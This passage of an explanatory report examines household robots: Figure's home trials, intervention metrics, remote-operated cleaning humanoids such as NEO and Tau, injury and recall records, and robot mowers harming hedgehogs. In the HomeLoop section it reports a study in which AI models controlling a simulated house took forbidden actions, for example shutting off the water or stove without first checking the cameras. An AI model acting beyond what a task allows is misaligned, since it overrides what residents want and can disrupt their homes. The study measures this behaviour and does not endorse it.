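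The comparison shows clearly that training on Index helped, but not that it works better than the usual approach of starting from an existing vision-language model, as Helix 02 did. Figure also reports that the model's errors in predicting movements fell steadily with each doubling of the Index data, up to eight times the starting amount. That is encouraging, but a model that predicts movements better may not finish more chores.

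极客公园 reports that two competitors were unimpressed. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as transfer. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, took the numbers as proof that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise at all. By his definition, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

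Zhao's objection is the better one because Ensslen's definition treats every failure in a new home as a failure of transfer, but a robot can also drop a towel in a familiar home. Figure's own data suggest that this happens often. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 model on the same task, although the earlier model had trained in the place where Figure tested it. If so, unfamiliar surroundings may not be the main cause of the failures. Figure doesn't claim to have solved the problem of general-purpose humanoids, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

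### How small errors add up

A robot can often fail at a chore with many steps even if it rarely fails at any one step. If a chore has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole chore about 60% of the time (0.95^10), assuming the steps are independent and it can't correct a mistake. To complete the chore 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

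Reversing the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often Helix 2.5 succeeded with each item. A 40% chance of putting away all of about 14 toys corresponds to 94% per toy, and the comparison model's 5% corresponds to 81%. An improvement of 13 percentage points per toy therefore makes the robot eight times as likely to put them all away. For towels, 62% for a set of four corresponds to about 89% per towel.

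Sunday's 99.1% was for single garments, so it is fairer to compare it with the per-towel figure. At 99.1% per garment, four in a row would succeed about 96% of the time. The gap between the two companies is therefore smaller than the difference between 99% and 56%, but there is still a gap. The tests also used different items and rules, and 极客公园 warns against comparing them directly.

The steps of a real chore are not independent, since a badly lit room, for instance, could make every toy harder to find. Robots can also correct some mistakes, so they finish long chores more often than the simple calculation implies. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one of Figure's videos, the robot failed to grasp the last item and tried again from another angle. Robots running Helix 2.5 also stepped back to get a better position, or walked round a bed to fix a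 fold. The completion rates already include such corrections, because an attempt counted as a success if the robot finished within the time limit.

### Interventions per hour

If people tidy up the scene before every attempt, a robot's success rate doesn't show how well it deals with the mess from its previous attempt. Tommoro therefore tests robots in continuous runs, usually of an hour. The robot repeats the same task, and people reset the scene only when it can't continue.

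An intervention in these runs is any event after which the robot needs outside help. Tommoro counts one when the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or when the operator stops it, for example with the emergency button. The mean time between interventions is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. Dividing 3,600 seconds by that mean gives the interventions per hour.

Tommoro tried this with a humanoid doing a logistics task, not a household chore, and compared its own model with π0.5:

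| | Habilis-β | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per hour | 124 | 19 |
| Mean time between interventions | 137.4 seconds | 46.1 seconds |
| Interventions per hour | About 26 | About 78 |
| Success rate | 82.7% | 19.6% |

The developer of one of the two models ran this contest, which is a reason for some suspicion about the gap between them. The results are more useful as an example of the method than as a comparison of the models. Even the better model was far from working alone, since someone had to step in about every two minutes. If a household were willing to step in once a week for a robot that works an hour a day, the mean time between interventions would have to be seven hours, about 180 times what the better model achieved.

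Counting interventions per hour can make a slow robot look more reliable than it is, because a robot that does less has fewer chances to need help. In Tommoro's simulated runs, its own model, Habilis-β, needed help about 92 times an hour and π0.5 about 118 times. But Habilis-β finished 573 tasks an hour and π0.5 only 120, so π0.5 needed roughly six times as much help per finished task.

A robot can also fail without needing an intervention. DYNA's napkin-folding robot had a success rate of 99.4%, so it must have misfolded about five napkins, but it kept working without help. An owner would much rather refold five napkins than stop to help the robot five times.

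### Whether the robot should act at all

In the trials so far, a person had already decided what the robot should do. A robot that runs a household would also have to decide whether to do anything. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated house with sensors, cameras, residents and a robot. They gave control to six AI models that understand both images and text, and ran each model through 20 tasks twice.

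Four of the tasks begin with the same smoke alarm, which can be caused by an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The model must switch off the stove and call the emergency services to pass the fire task, but must leave the stove on throughout and call nobody to pass the cooking task. Software checks each task's conditions during the run and at the end, and the model passes only if all of them hold.

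The best model, Astra, scored 61.9% on a measure that gives equal weight to five groups of tasks. Across all six models, 122 of 240 runs failed. In 59 of the failed runs, an object or part of the house ended up in the wrong state. In 42, the model did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water because of a spilled watering can. In 16, it missed a required action. No model locked the house after the resident had gone out.

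Over-reaction was common but not universal. Gemma, a model with published weights, never took a forbidden action in the main test, but it failed eight times by not acting when it should have. Three other models, including Astra, usually switched off the stove or the water within a second of an alarm, and in 39 of 40 cases they did so before looking at any image.

A robot that turns off the stove without checking fails if somebody is cooking. Some people might still want it to turn off the stove first, but ElMallah and colleagues reasonably reply that it has time to check. The overheating pan doesn't catch fire until 170 seconds after the alarm, and the models that looked first typically took only 17 to 25 seconds of simulated time to act. The clock stops while a model works out its answer, but adding the real delays changed the outcome of just one run.

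The balance between the two kinds of error depends partly on the mix of tasks. Each model received eight harmless or false hazard alarms and six real ones. In most homes, burnt toast is far more common than fire, so a robot that responded the same way would probably do even worse there.

ElMallah and colleagues also tried Gemma in ten other simulated homes. It passed 42% of the tasks there, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It also took forbidden actions in 15 runs, after taking none in the main test, so a model that avoids such actions in one home can still take them in another. The simulator handles the details of walking and gripping, so a real robot's physical errors, such as dropping towels, would add to these failures.

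A model that makes good decisions could in principle supervise one that moves the robot's arms. Anthropic found that language models are getting better at recognising when a vision-language-action model is about to fail. But the two models together still did somewhat worse than the vision-language-action model alone, except on tasks it couldn't do by itself.

### When a robot saves time

For an owner, the point of all this is to spend less time on chores. Let *H* be the minutes a person needs for the chore, *P* the minutes of preparation for the robot, *p* the robot's success rate, *R* the minutes it takes to rescue a failed attempt, and *W* the minutes somebody spends watching. The average time saved per chore is:

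*H* − *P* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *W*

In an invented example, a chore takes the owner 15 minutes, preparing for the robot takes 3, and rescuing it takes 10. At Figure's 56% success rate, the robot fails 44% of the time, so rescues take an average of 4.4 minutes per chore. The owner saves 15 − 3 − 4.4 = 7.6 minutes, not counting time spent watching the robot. If they stand next to it for eight minutes in case it breaks something, doing the chore themselves would have been quicker.

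The time a rescue takes matters as much as the success rate. If the owner has to clear up and then do the whole chore by hand, a rescue might take 25 minutes, and the time saved drops to one minute. With the same rescue time and a 90% success rate, the robot would save 9.5 minutes. Rivière and Denain write that many people might pay around $20,000 for a robot that is more than 90% reliable at folding laundry and cleaning.

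Many failures under Figure's rules would be easy to fix. A robot that puts away 13 of 14 toys has failed, but the owner only has to pick up one toy. The 40% completion rate for tidying may therefore make the robot look less useful than it is. Checking this would require knowing how many toys were left on the floor and how many attempts ended because somebody had to stop the robot for safety.

It is hard to save time by giving a robot a short chore. In the video that 智东西 describes, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Rivière and Denain estimate that Figure's robots fold towels about five times more slowly than people, so a person would need roughly a minute to fold the four. An owner who spends longer than that clearing a table for the robot has lost time. Larger loads spread the preparation over more towels, but they give the robot more chances to make a mistake.

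Rivière and Denain argue that a robot's slowness matters little in a home because people can do something else while it works, but this is true only if nobody has to watch it.

### What developers' trials leave out

Even 140 attempts per chore are a short test of a machine that a family might use for years. The Roombas in Atlanta developed more faults over the months, and a humanoid has many more joints and motors that can wear out. During trials, companies can also replace a worn part or a faulty robot between attempts, while an owner would have to wait for a repair.

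Figure rented its test homes, so presumably no family was living in them. In an occupied home, a toddler could take toys back out of the basket, or a dog could lie down on the duvet. A household robot would also have to cope with stairs, fragile objects and hot appliances, according to Gulf News. Some of these would lower the success rate, and others could turn an ordinary failure into an injury.

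The trials also had trained staff present who knew when to stop the robot and could start the next attempt after a failure. Staff sometimes helped in smaller ways, and in the tidying video someone handed the robot its basket. An owner would have to judge whether a robot that has paused over a wine glass is about to correct itself or drop the glass. Developers could measure how well owners judge this by leaving the robot with people who have never seen it and counting how often they step in, both when they need to and when they don't. Press tests of the humanoids NEO and Tau can't provide this measurement if a remote operator does part of the work.

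## Humanoids in customers' homes, with remote operators

Since May 2026, customers in San Francisco have hired humanoids to clean their homes. A remote operator in another building usually does part of the work, so the household shares supervision of the robot with someone it never meets. Each can see or reach things that the other can't. Fewer people, if any, own a humanoid. NEO, the best-known one for private buyers, was still on pre-order in October.

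### Deposits, test homes and paid visits

NEO is a soft-covered humanoid that the Norwegian-American company 1X launched in October 2025. 1X (2026) reports that it sold out its first year's production, over 10,000 robots, within five days. These were reservations, and most buyers still have to decide whether to pay for the robot itself. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, puts the deposit at $200 and the price at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription.

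In April 2026, 1X was sending robots from its Californian factory to its own laboratory and to "internal home testing", and it planned to start shipping to customers later that year. In July, Mielnik expected NEO to be in American homes at the end of 2026. On 9 October, *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described it as a robot to pre-order. The 10,000 reservations are therefore evidence of interest in NEO, but not of how well it works in customers' homes.

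Figure has no known private customers either. Before the company's Figure 03 came out, TIME reported that the robot would not be ready for home use at launch. The 30 homes in Figure's September trials were rented test sites.

Gatsby, a San Francisco start-up, appears to have been the first company to send a humanoid to a paying customer's home. Barrientos, in *Gatsby's Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*, dates the visit to 14 May 2026 and calls it the first consumer home cleaning by a humanoid in the United States. Gatsby picked the customer at random from a waiting list, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. Customers book through an iPhone app and pay $150 regardless of the home's size.

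Fox News reports that Gatsby describes its robots as full-size humanoids. The company doesn't build the robots itself, and Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco* reports that Gatsby often uses the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. But the G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, too short to be full-size by IFR's definition. None of these accounts gives the share of the cleaning that the robot did without human help.

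Tau Robotics, also in San Francisco, opened its cleaning service to the public in late July. It had completed a couple of hundred cleanings by early November, according to *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's test.

### How much NEO does by itself

When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). Dr. Web's *1X NEO Humanoid* (2026) reports that in this test NEO could load a dishwasher but failed to crack a walnut.

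The dishwasher result shows that NEO's arms and hands can do the job when a person decides on the movements, but it is no evidence that the software could do it alone. The walnut result probably shows more about the body, since the operator presumably knew how to crack one. It may also be out of date, because in July 2026 1X presented new hands with touch sensors and control over how hard they grip. However, Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

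The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes a different demonstration, in which NEO walked through the dining room and kitchen by itself while a technician guided its hands with a virtual-reality headset and two joysticks. This split makes sense because walking across a kitchen takes less precision than handling the objects in it. The technician, a company employee, also spoke for NEO.

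A claim also circulates that NEO is 60 to 70% autonomous, but it can't be traced to a trial, a press test or a company document. Even with a source, the figure would be hard to interpret, because autonomy can be measured by time or by tasks completed. If NEO spends three minutes walking between the table and the dishwasher by itself, and an operator spends two minutes moving its hands, the robot is autonomous for 60% of the time but handles none of the dishes without the operator.

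It would be more useful to know how many minutes of human control each chore takes and how many times an hour an operator has to take over. 1X should be able to count both, at least when an operator logs in to the robot.

### What the owner controls in an Expert Mode session

1X calls this kind of help Expert Mode. An employee wearing a headset takes over NEO's body and cameras for a chore the robot can't do yet. Fortune lists cleaning the bathroom and vacuuming as examples. Vacuuming is surprising, since a disc-shaped robot that costs a few hundred dollars can do it alone.

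A session starts with the owner, who schedules it and then admits the operator. A light on the robot changes to show that a person is in control. The owner can set no-go zones, and the software blurs people in the picture that the operator sees. Each of these controls protects something different:

| Control | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Gives the household time to put away letters and get dressed | Anything nobody thought to put away |
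| Admitting the operator | Keeps operators from connecting unannounced | Guests, children and flatmates, who may not have agreed |
| Changed light | Warns people in the room that somebody is watching | Anyone who can't see the light or doesn't know what it means |
| No-go zones | Keep the robot out of certain areas | Whatever the camera can see through an open door, and fragile things in permitted rooms |
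| Blurring | Hides people | Post, medicine boxes, computer screens, valuables and the layout of the home |

No-go zones also depend on the robot's estimate of its own position. Giraff-X often lost its position, and a robot that locates itself on the wrong side of a door can enter a no-go zone without detecting it. NEO may well locate itself more reliably, but nobody outside the company has measured this in an occupied home.

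Blurring may even make a session less safe, because an operator who sees a person only as a blur could miss a frightened expression or a raised hand. This is hard to avoid, since the details that identify a person often also show what the person is about to do.

Owners can in principle refuse to let any operator connect, but Mielnik writes that operators will control the robot at first because it can't yet work fully autonomously. An owner who refuses therefore pays the same $499 a month for a robot that does fewer chores. People who dislike being watched will have to decide whether to let an operator watch each time something needs cleaning.

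1X also collects data from the robot's work. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's assurance that it doesn't sell this data or use it to profile owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Opting out limits what 1X does with the data later, but an operator cleaning the bathroom through the robot still needs to see it.

### An hour's cleaning by Tau

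Tau's customers don't own the robot, so they have less to set up and less to lose if it disappoints them. Alexander Koch and Cornelia Weinzierl founded the company in 2024 and began with experiments on robot arms. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that Tau had eight humanoids in August and used most of them for development. It limited sessions to an hour and accepted only customers with an invitation code. In September, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported that people were joining a waiting list.

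The robot is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which draws on a Reuters report. It has rubber soles and wears Pilates socks for extra grip. Its hands are 3D-printed claws, and antennae on its head connect it to Tau's headquarters.

Before the visit, the customer names any off-limits areas. Bedrooms and bathrooms are excluded unless the customer includes them. Tau generally sends two robots and drops them off with a supervisor, according to menow.fr's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients*, which draws on the company's own documents. The customer must stay home during the visit, while a trained remote operator watches through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Koch told KTVU that a human operator and AI jointly control each humanoid, and a supervisor can let the robot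 do a task autonomously and then take over again.

Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. Newsit reports that it needs a remote operator to load and unload the dishwasher, make the bed, change the sheets, clean the toilet and scrub the bath. It also needs one to fold laundry. For some of these tasks, the operator performs the motions and sensors transmit them to the robot, which copies them.

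The jobs that need no operator are thus the ones that robot vacuums with mops already do. A humanoid can also handle the toilet, the bath and the bed, but for those the customer is paying for a remote operator's work. Weinzierl also gave no success rate for vacuuming. Early in its training, the robot could miss spots behind or under tables and chairs, a common complaint about much cheaper machines.

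Tau's prices have changed since the launch. At the end of July, the price was $30 an hour for selected applicants, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). By November, a weekly visit by two robots cost $60 and a one-off visit cost $100. Human cleaners in San Francisco charge an average of $85 an hour, or about $150 for a standard clean, according to figures from the consumer site Angi cited by Newsit.

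At that rate, $60 buys about 42 minutes of a human cleaner's time. Tau's weekly service is a bargain if its two robots get more done in a visit than a person would in that time, which is far from certain because the robots are slow. Gatsby's flat fee equals the average price of a standard clean by a person, so it makes sense mainly for large homes or curious people.

### Two visits to a reporter's home

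MIT Technology Review's reporter booked Tau without at first saying they were a journalist, so the first visit was probably close to what other customers got. The robot had trouble on the building's front stairs, then stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over.

According to Newsroom America, Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. If she was right, the stalls were caused by a technical failure outside the home, which Tau's customer could neither see nor fix. Residents could often free a stuck Giraff-X themselves. The stairs were a separate problem. Newsit lists stairs among the surfaces the robot can manage, but evidently it can't always manage them.

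Tau didn't charge for the visit and offered another, which went more smoothly, though the robot still left taps dripping and knocked things over. Overall, the magazine found the robots thorough but slow.

Knocking something over is a slip, and leaving a tap dripping looks like a lapse, although the summary doesn't show whether the operator or the software was responsible. A dripping tap is trivial when the customer is home, but it could cause a flood if nobody is there and the basin is plugged, which is one good reason for Tau to require customers to stay.

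The second visit may also have been better than usual, because Tau had just disappointed this customer and may have known by then that the customer was a journalist. Either way, two visits are too few to estimate how often the service fails.

Other testers ran into the limits of the robot's hands. In October, a MarketWatch reporter had two Tau robots clean a flat. Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet* reports that they vacuumed, dusted and washed floors well but had much more trouble loading the dishwasher. A remote operator can help the robot decide what to do but can't make its hands more dexterous, so some of these chores will remain difficult until Tau fits better hands, however good its software becomes.

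Customers have been fairly kind about the robots. One woman hired a Tau robot for an hour in August to make the bed, clean the bathroom and vacuum. It was slower than a human cleaner, she found, but she didn't have to redo anything. Her video of the visit drew about 4.5 million views in three days. Another customer found the robot's clumsiness almost endearing and compared the robot to a child learning a task. She was especially glad to have it clean the toilet while she read a book. A 31-year-old man who works in technology told Reuters that the robot was fairly good at spraying and wiping a surface but less effective on the bath.

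These people volunteered to try something new, and most had the robot in their home for about an hour, too short for the novelty to wear off. Nobody has published an account of a household's tenth weekly visit from Tau, when people may find a clumsy robot less endearing.

### Who hears, and who can stop the robot

The customer in the flat can see and hear the whole room, while the operator has only a close view of whatever the robot is facing. Tau keeps the microphones off, so the operator hears nothing. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that the operator can talk to the customer through a one-way speaker.

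Tau allows anyone present to ask for the session to stop, but the robot's microphones are off, so the operator can't hear someone shout "stop" at it. Suppose the robot is bending over the bath with its head and wrist cameras all pointed at the taps, and a customer behind it sees its elbow moving towards a glass shelf. She calls out, but the operator doesn't hear her, and the elbow knocks the shelf down. To get the operator's attention, she would have had to step in front of a camera and wave, or reach someone from Tau another way.

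Calling out is also what most people would do, because the robot has a head and a human voice sometimes comes out of it. Someone the operator has just spoken to will reasonably expect the operator to hear a reply.

Instructions given before the visit can also fail. A customer might tell Tau to leave an antique cabinet alone. This will probably work if software keeps the robot out of that part of the room, but an operator who has to remember the instruction while steering two arms around unfamiliar furniture will sometimes forget it. The operator also can't hear a spoken reminder during the visit.

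Few people want a stranger listening to their conversations, so it makes sense to keep the microphones off. But every channel that Tau closes to protect privacy is one the customer could have used to supervise the robot. A large stop button on the robot or in an app would avoid this conflict, as would software on the robot that recognises the word "stop" without sending sound to the operator. 1X plans something loosely similar for NEO, whose onboard computer handles safety-critical functions without relying heavily on the cloud.

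Stopping a humanoid is harder than stopping a vacuum, because a robot on two legs may fall over if it loses power. To stop safely, it would have to hold its arms still and keep its balance. It would have to do the same if its connection failed, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' advice to keep core functions running locally matters even more for a 35 kg humanoid.

Shared supervision can also lead each person to rely too much on the other. A customer who sees the robot approach a vase may assume that the operator has seen the vase too, while the operator assumes that she has moved anything valuable. Tau's rules require the customer to be present, but she can follow them while reading in the next room, where she isn't supervising the robot. If the service required her to watch for the whole hour, though, it would save her no time.

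In a simpler arrangement, the Chinese robotics company X Square and the home-help platform 58.com send a robot to work beside a human cleaner in Beijing and Shenzhen. The service costs 149 yuan ($22) for three hours, according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026). AI operates the robot, though an engineer helped it into the flat that AFP visited. The cleaner could see and hear what was happening and reach the robot within seconds. She said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit", so the service has better supervision but still needs a cleaner.

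### Who answers for damage

Nobody outside the home was steering the Roomba that broke a mirror in Atlanta. If a Tau robot breaks a mirror, the cause could be the software, the remote operator, a poor connection between them, or a customer forgetting to mention that the mirror was loose.

Tau could probably establish who or what moved the arm, because it records video, sensor readings and the operator's commands. The customer has only seen the robot knock over a mirror. A customer who asks Tau to delete the footage to protect their privacy may therefore be deleting the best evidence for a claim.

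For a hired service, it shouldn't matter much to the customer whether the software or an operator was in control, because Tau supplies both. Robots that people own will raise harder cases. An owner might tell NEO to clear the table, the software might pick up a glass badly, and an operator might take over a moment before it falls. All three would have played a part, and a fair contract would have to settle in advance who pays. Fox News listed accountability among the questions that Gatsby's service raises. Newsroom America reports that Tau waived the fee for the failed visit, but doesn't say whether the things the robot knocked over were damaged or who would have paid for them.

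### Are the operators worth the loss of privacy?

The companies have a reasonable case for using operators. A person can recognise a wine glass or a sleeping cat more reliably than today's software can, and can decide that a chore is better left alone. An operator can also complete at least some chores that a fully autonomous humanoid would leave unfinished.

It is not known whether operators also prevent accidents, because nobody has published a comparison. Tau's record is too short to answer the question. Even if none of 200 visits had led to an injury, the true rate could be as high as about one injury in 70 visits.

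Tau also argues that it needs the data. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes the company's bet that humanoids can succeed in cluttered, unpredictable homes, where automation has struggled. Tau says the only way it knows to build an autonomous robot is "to learn from real work in real homes". This is partly persuasive, since an operator who picks up a dropped sponge demonstrates how to recover from a mistake, which most training examples lack. But a couple of hundred visits produce only a few hundred hours of video, and all the homes are in San Francisco and belong to people who don't mind cameras, some of whom probably tidied up before the visit.

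The recordings also help explain the price. Each hour a customer bought for $30 required at least an hour of an operator's time, a share of a supervisor's time, and the use of a robot, so the fee can hardly have covered the cost. The footage of customers' homes is valuable to the company and makes up some of the difference.

Critics object to the terms of that exchange. Customers can't opt out of recording. Tau trains its models on the footage without blurring faces, and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion. The Gadgeteer points out that Tau's licence to use the footage is perpetual, even if the customer closes their account. Deleting the video can't undo training already done on it. Besides the operator, the people with access include engineers, outside contractors who store and process data and, if there is a complaint or a problem, supervisors and support staff.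 Tau promises not to sell the data or use facial recognition, but customers can't check this, and footage of this kind can leak, as it has from robot vacuums.

TechRadar also describes fears on Reddit that a stranger could use the robot to ransack a home. A human cleaner can open the same drawers and, unlike a remote operator, can pocket something. The objection about recording seems stronger, because a human cleaner doesn't leave an employer with a permanent film of what was in the drawers.

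The complaint that companies overstate their robots' autonomy fits some of them better than others. Tau is open about its operators, and most of the confusion comes from short videos that don't show them. As menow.fr notes, seeing a robot handle a tool in a flat doesn't prove that it chose each movement itself. 1X invites more confusion, because its April announcement promised one of the first "consumer-ready" general-purpose humanoids, although operators will do some of the robot's work at first. A customer who takes "consumer-ready" literally may pay too much, or undress in front of what she believes is only a machine. The experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

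Relying on operators is easier to defend for a cheap hourly service than for a $20,000 purchase. A dissatisfied Tau customer can go back to a human cleaner the following week. Switching back is harder for someone who has bought a robot that depends on its maker's staff for difficult chores. eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes a similar dependence in a stationary machine that only folds laundry.

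Staffing could also become a problem. If 10,000 NEO owners each booked one hour of Expert Mode a week, 1X would need about 250 full-time operators, and more if many owners wanted the same hours. 1X plans to be able to build over 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. At that scale, one hour a week per robot would require 2,500 operators for each year's production, or fewer if the robots could do more chores on their own by then.

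## Injuries, recalls and harm to animals

Injuries caused by household robots can enter the public record through hospitals, complaints, recalls, medical articles or the news, but many probably never do. The records contain few people hurt by these robots. The most detailed tests of the injuries robot mowers cause used dead hedgehogs.

### How an injury becomes a record

The main source of hospital data on product-related injuries in the United States is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which also announces recalls. According to *Lawn Mower-Related Lower Extremity Injuries Treated at United States Emergency Departments*, the system records these injuries from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals, chosen at random from more than 5,000. Each case is weighted to produce a national estimate.

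Tracking injuries through a sample of hospitals works well for common injuries but badly for rare ones. About one hospital in 50 takes part, so if robot mowers sent 50 Americans a year to emergency departments, the sample would include about one of them a year on average, and none in roughly a third of years.

The type of mower may be recorded only in the short narrative that accompanies a case. *Children treated for lawn mower-related injuries in US emergency departments, 1990-2014* (2017) notes that most earlier studies did not use these narratives. Its data end in 2014, so they provide little information about the robot mowers now on sale.

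The other records have different gaps:

| Record | How a case gets there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complaint | The owner writes one | Harm the owner doesn't report; nobody checks the cause |
| Recall | A company or regulator finds a defect | Harm from robots that meet the rules |
| Medical article | Doctors write up their patients | Injuries too mild for that hospital, and the number of robots in use |
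| News | Somebody films the accident, or it is unusual | Ordinary accidents in private homes |
| Animal rescue centre | Someone finds the animal alive | Animals that die out of sight |

### Recalls for fires and blades

Most of the recalls below concern fire. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) and *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) cover pool-cleaning robots. A notice from CPSC (2008) covers a mower with dangerous blades.

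| Robot | Units | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiper Seagull Pro | About 32,660, plus 2,530 in Canada | Adapter can overheat | Replacement |
| Wybot S1 and Osprey 700 Max | About 5,000 | Lithium-ion battery can overheat | Replacement |
| LawnBott mower, four models | About 530 | Blades keep turning when someone lifts the mower, and a foot can reach them from the side | Repair |

The units are robots sold with the defect, not robots that caught fire or cut someone.

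Mowers can also be a fire risk while charging. Justia's *Recalls* lists a March 2023 recall of the docking stations for STIHL's iMOW mowers because of a fire hazard. In Britain, Martin's *Product recall* reports fires in two Husqvarna models, the Automower 435X and 535, as they charged, and Husqvarna is replacing and updating them. Supervising mowers while they work does not prevent such fires, because they return to the dock by themselves, often when nobody is around.

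Robot floor vacuums are by far the best-selling household robots, but none seems to have been recalled in the United States. Ordinary vacuums have been recalled because of their lithium-ion batteries, a type that robot vacuums also use. CPSC's *Vacuum Cleaners* lists a July 2026 recall of about 3,660 cordless Rowenta vacuums whose batteries can ignite.

Some official checks cover only manuals and warning stickers, so they can't detect a blade that fails to stop. Inspectors from Arbetsmiljöverket, Sweden's work environment authority, visited shops around Stockholm unannounced and opened the boxes of robot mowers. They looked for a manual in Swedish and for warning stickers, including one about disabling the mower before lifting it.

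### Robot mowers and children

Doctors have written a good deal about lawn mower injuries in children, but little of it concerns robotic mowers. Koskimäki and Sinikumpu (2026), in *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment*, found ten children under 13 who needed surgery for such injuries at Oulu University Hospital in Finland between 2009 and 2023. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the injuries, and none of the children had been operating the mower.

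Nobody seems to have published a medical study specifically of people injured by robot mowers. Such injuries may be rare, or doctors may record them simply as mower injuries. Many robot mowers have small blades that fold back when they hit something hard. These should do less damage than a ride-on mower's blades, but they could still badly cut a child's toes.

In 2018, Stiftung Warentest used dummy feet and fingers to simulate accidents with eight robot mowers. The Star (2018) reports that all eight recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two failed to stop for a crawling child and drove over the dummy feet.

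Four years later, the mowers still had safety problems. Jungfer (2022), in *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*, writes that three models would have earned a "good" based on mowing alone, but the testers criticised the risk to children and small animals. According to Jungfer, no mower earned a "good" in the 2024 test, though seven of the eight passed the European safety standard for children's feet. Stiftung Warentest had set stricter requirements because it also wanted to test for injuries to children's arms. A mower that is legal to sell can therefore still be dangerous if left running near a crawling child.

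### What mowers did to hedgehogs

Hedgehogs look for food on lawns at night, when some owners run their robotic mowers. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They placed a carcass three metres in front of the mower, in most cases far enough for the mower to reach full speed, and sent the mower straight at the carcass.

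The 216 tests ran each mower model at hedgehogs of four sizes, from juveniles under 200 g to large adults. Each hedgehog lay with its back to the mower, then with its belly to the mower, and finally stood facing it.

No mower avoided a hedgehog without touching it first, not even those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected the smallest juveniles. In 36 tests the mower passed over a juvenile without visibly injuring it, because the animal was lower than the blades.

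In the other 180 tests, the blades injured the hedgehog 45 times (25%). The injuries ranged from punctures about 1 cm long to a partial decapitation. In another 28 tests the mower drove onto the hedgehog, but the blades didn't break the skin. The risk varied a lot with the mower's design:

| Feature | Tests with an injury |
|---|---|
| Fixed blades | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Pivoting blades | 18 of 130 (14%) |
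| No skid plate | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Skid plate, a guard for the blades | 1 of 38 (3%) |
| Rear-wheel drive | 44 of 151 (29%) |
| Front-wheel drive | 1 of 29 (3%) |

None of these features guarantees safety. Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 had pivoting blades and injured the hedgehog in eight of nine tests, while another Honda with pivoting blades caused no injuries in twelve tests. Husqvarna's Automower 105 was the only model with pivoting blades, a skid plate and front-wheel drive, and it still caused one injury in ten tests.

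The analysis also wrongly treated every test as independent, even though ten tests of one mower mostly show how that mower performs. As a result, a feature shared by two or three good models can look protective by chance.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)*, allowed for differences between models and found no clear effect of any technical feature. But they used only their 147 newer tests for this analysis, and just two of the 19 models in those tests had fixed blades, so it was unlikely to detect a difference between blade types. The earlier warning about fixed blades still seems sensible.

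Most of the newer tests took place in a hall at Husqvarna's headquarters, on a coconut mat, with hedgehogs weighing 250 to 600 g in six positions. In one test, a mower turned away before touching the hedgehog, but it drove onto the animal when the researchers repeated the test. The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about 7 cm tall and lower for bigger ones. Mower models that the researchers had not tested before generally did less harm.

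### From dead hedgehogs to live ones

Hedgehogs don't always run from robot mowers, although they can run at up to 50 metres a minute and Husqvarna's mowers reach only 21 to 39. *Facing Danger* tested how live hedgehogs react to a disarmed mower. The position the researchers recorded most often (43%) was standing with the snout tucked inwards.

Nobody knows how many hedgehogs robot mowers injure. In Germany, rescuers reported 370 hedgehogs with cuts over 16 months, and 47% of them died or had to be put down. The evidence that robot mowers caused these injuries is indirect, although Cosmos' *Robot grass cutters are mowing down wildlife* attributes all 370 to them. In an announcement on the German science news service idw, Anne Berger of the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research points out that the number of injuries was about the same every day of the week. Germans may legally use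 robot mowers on Sundays, but not trimmers or ordinary mowers, so there should be fewer injuries on Sundays if trimmers and ordinary mowers caused most of them.

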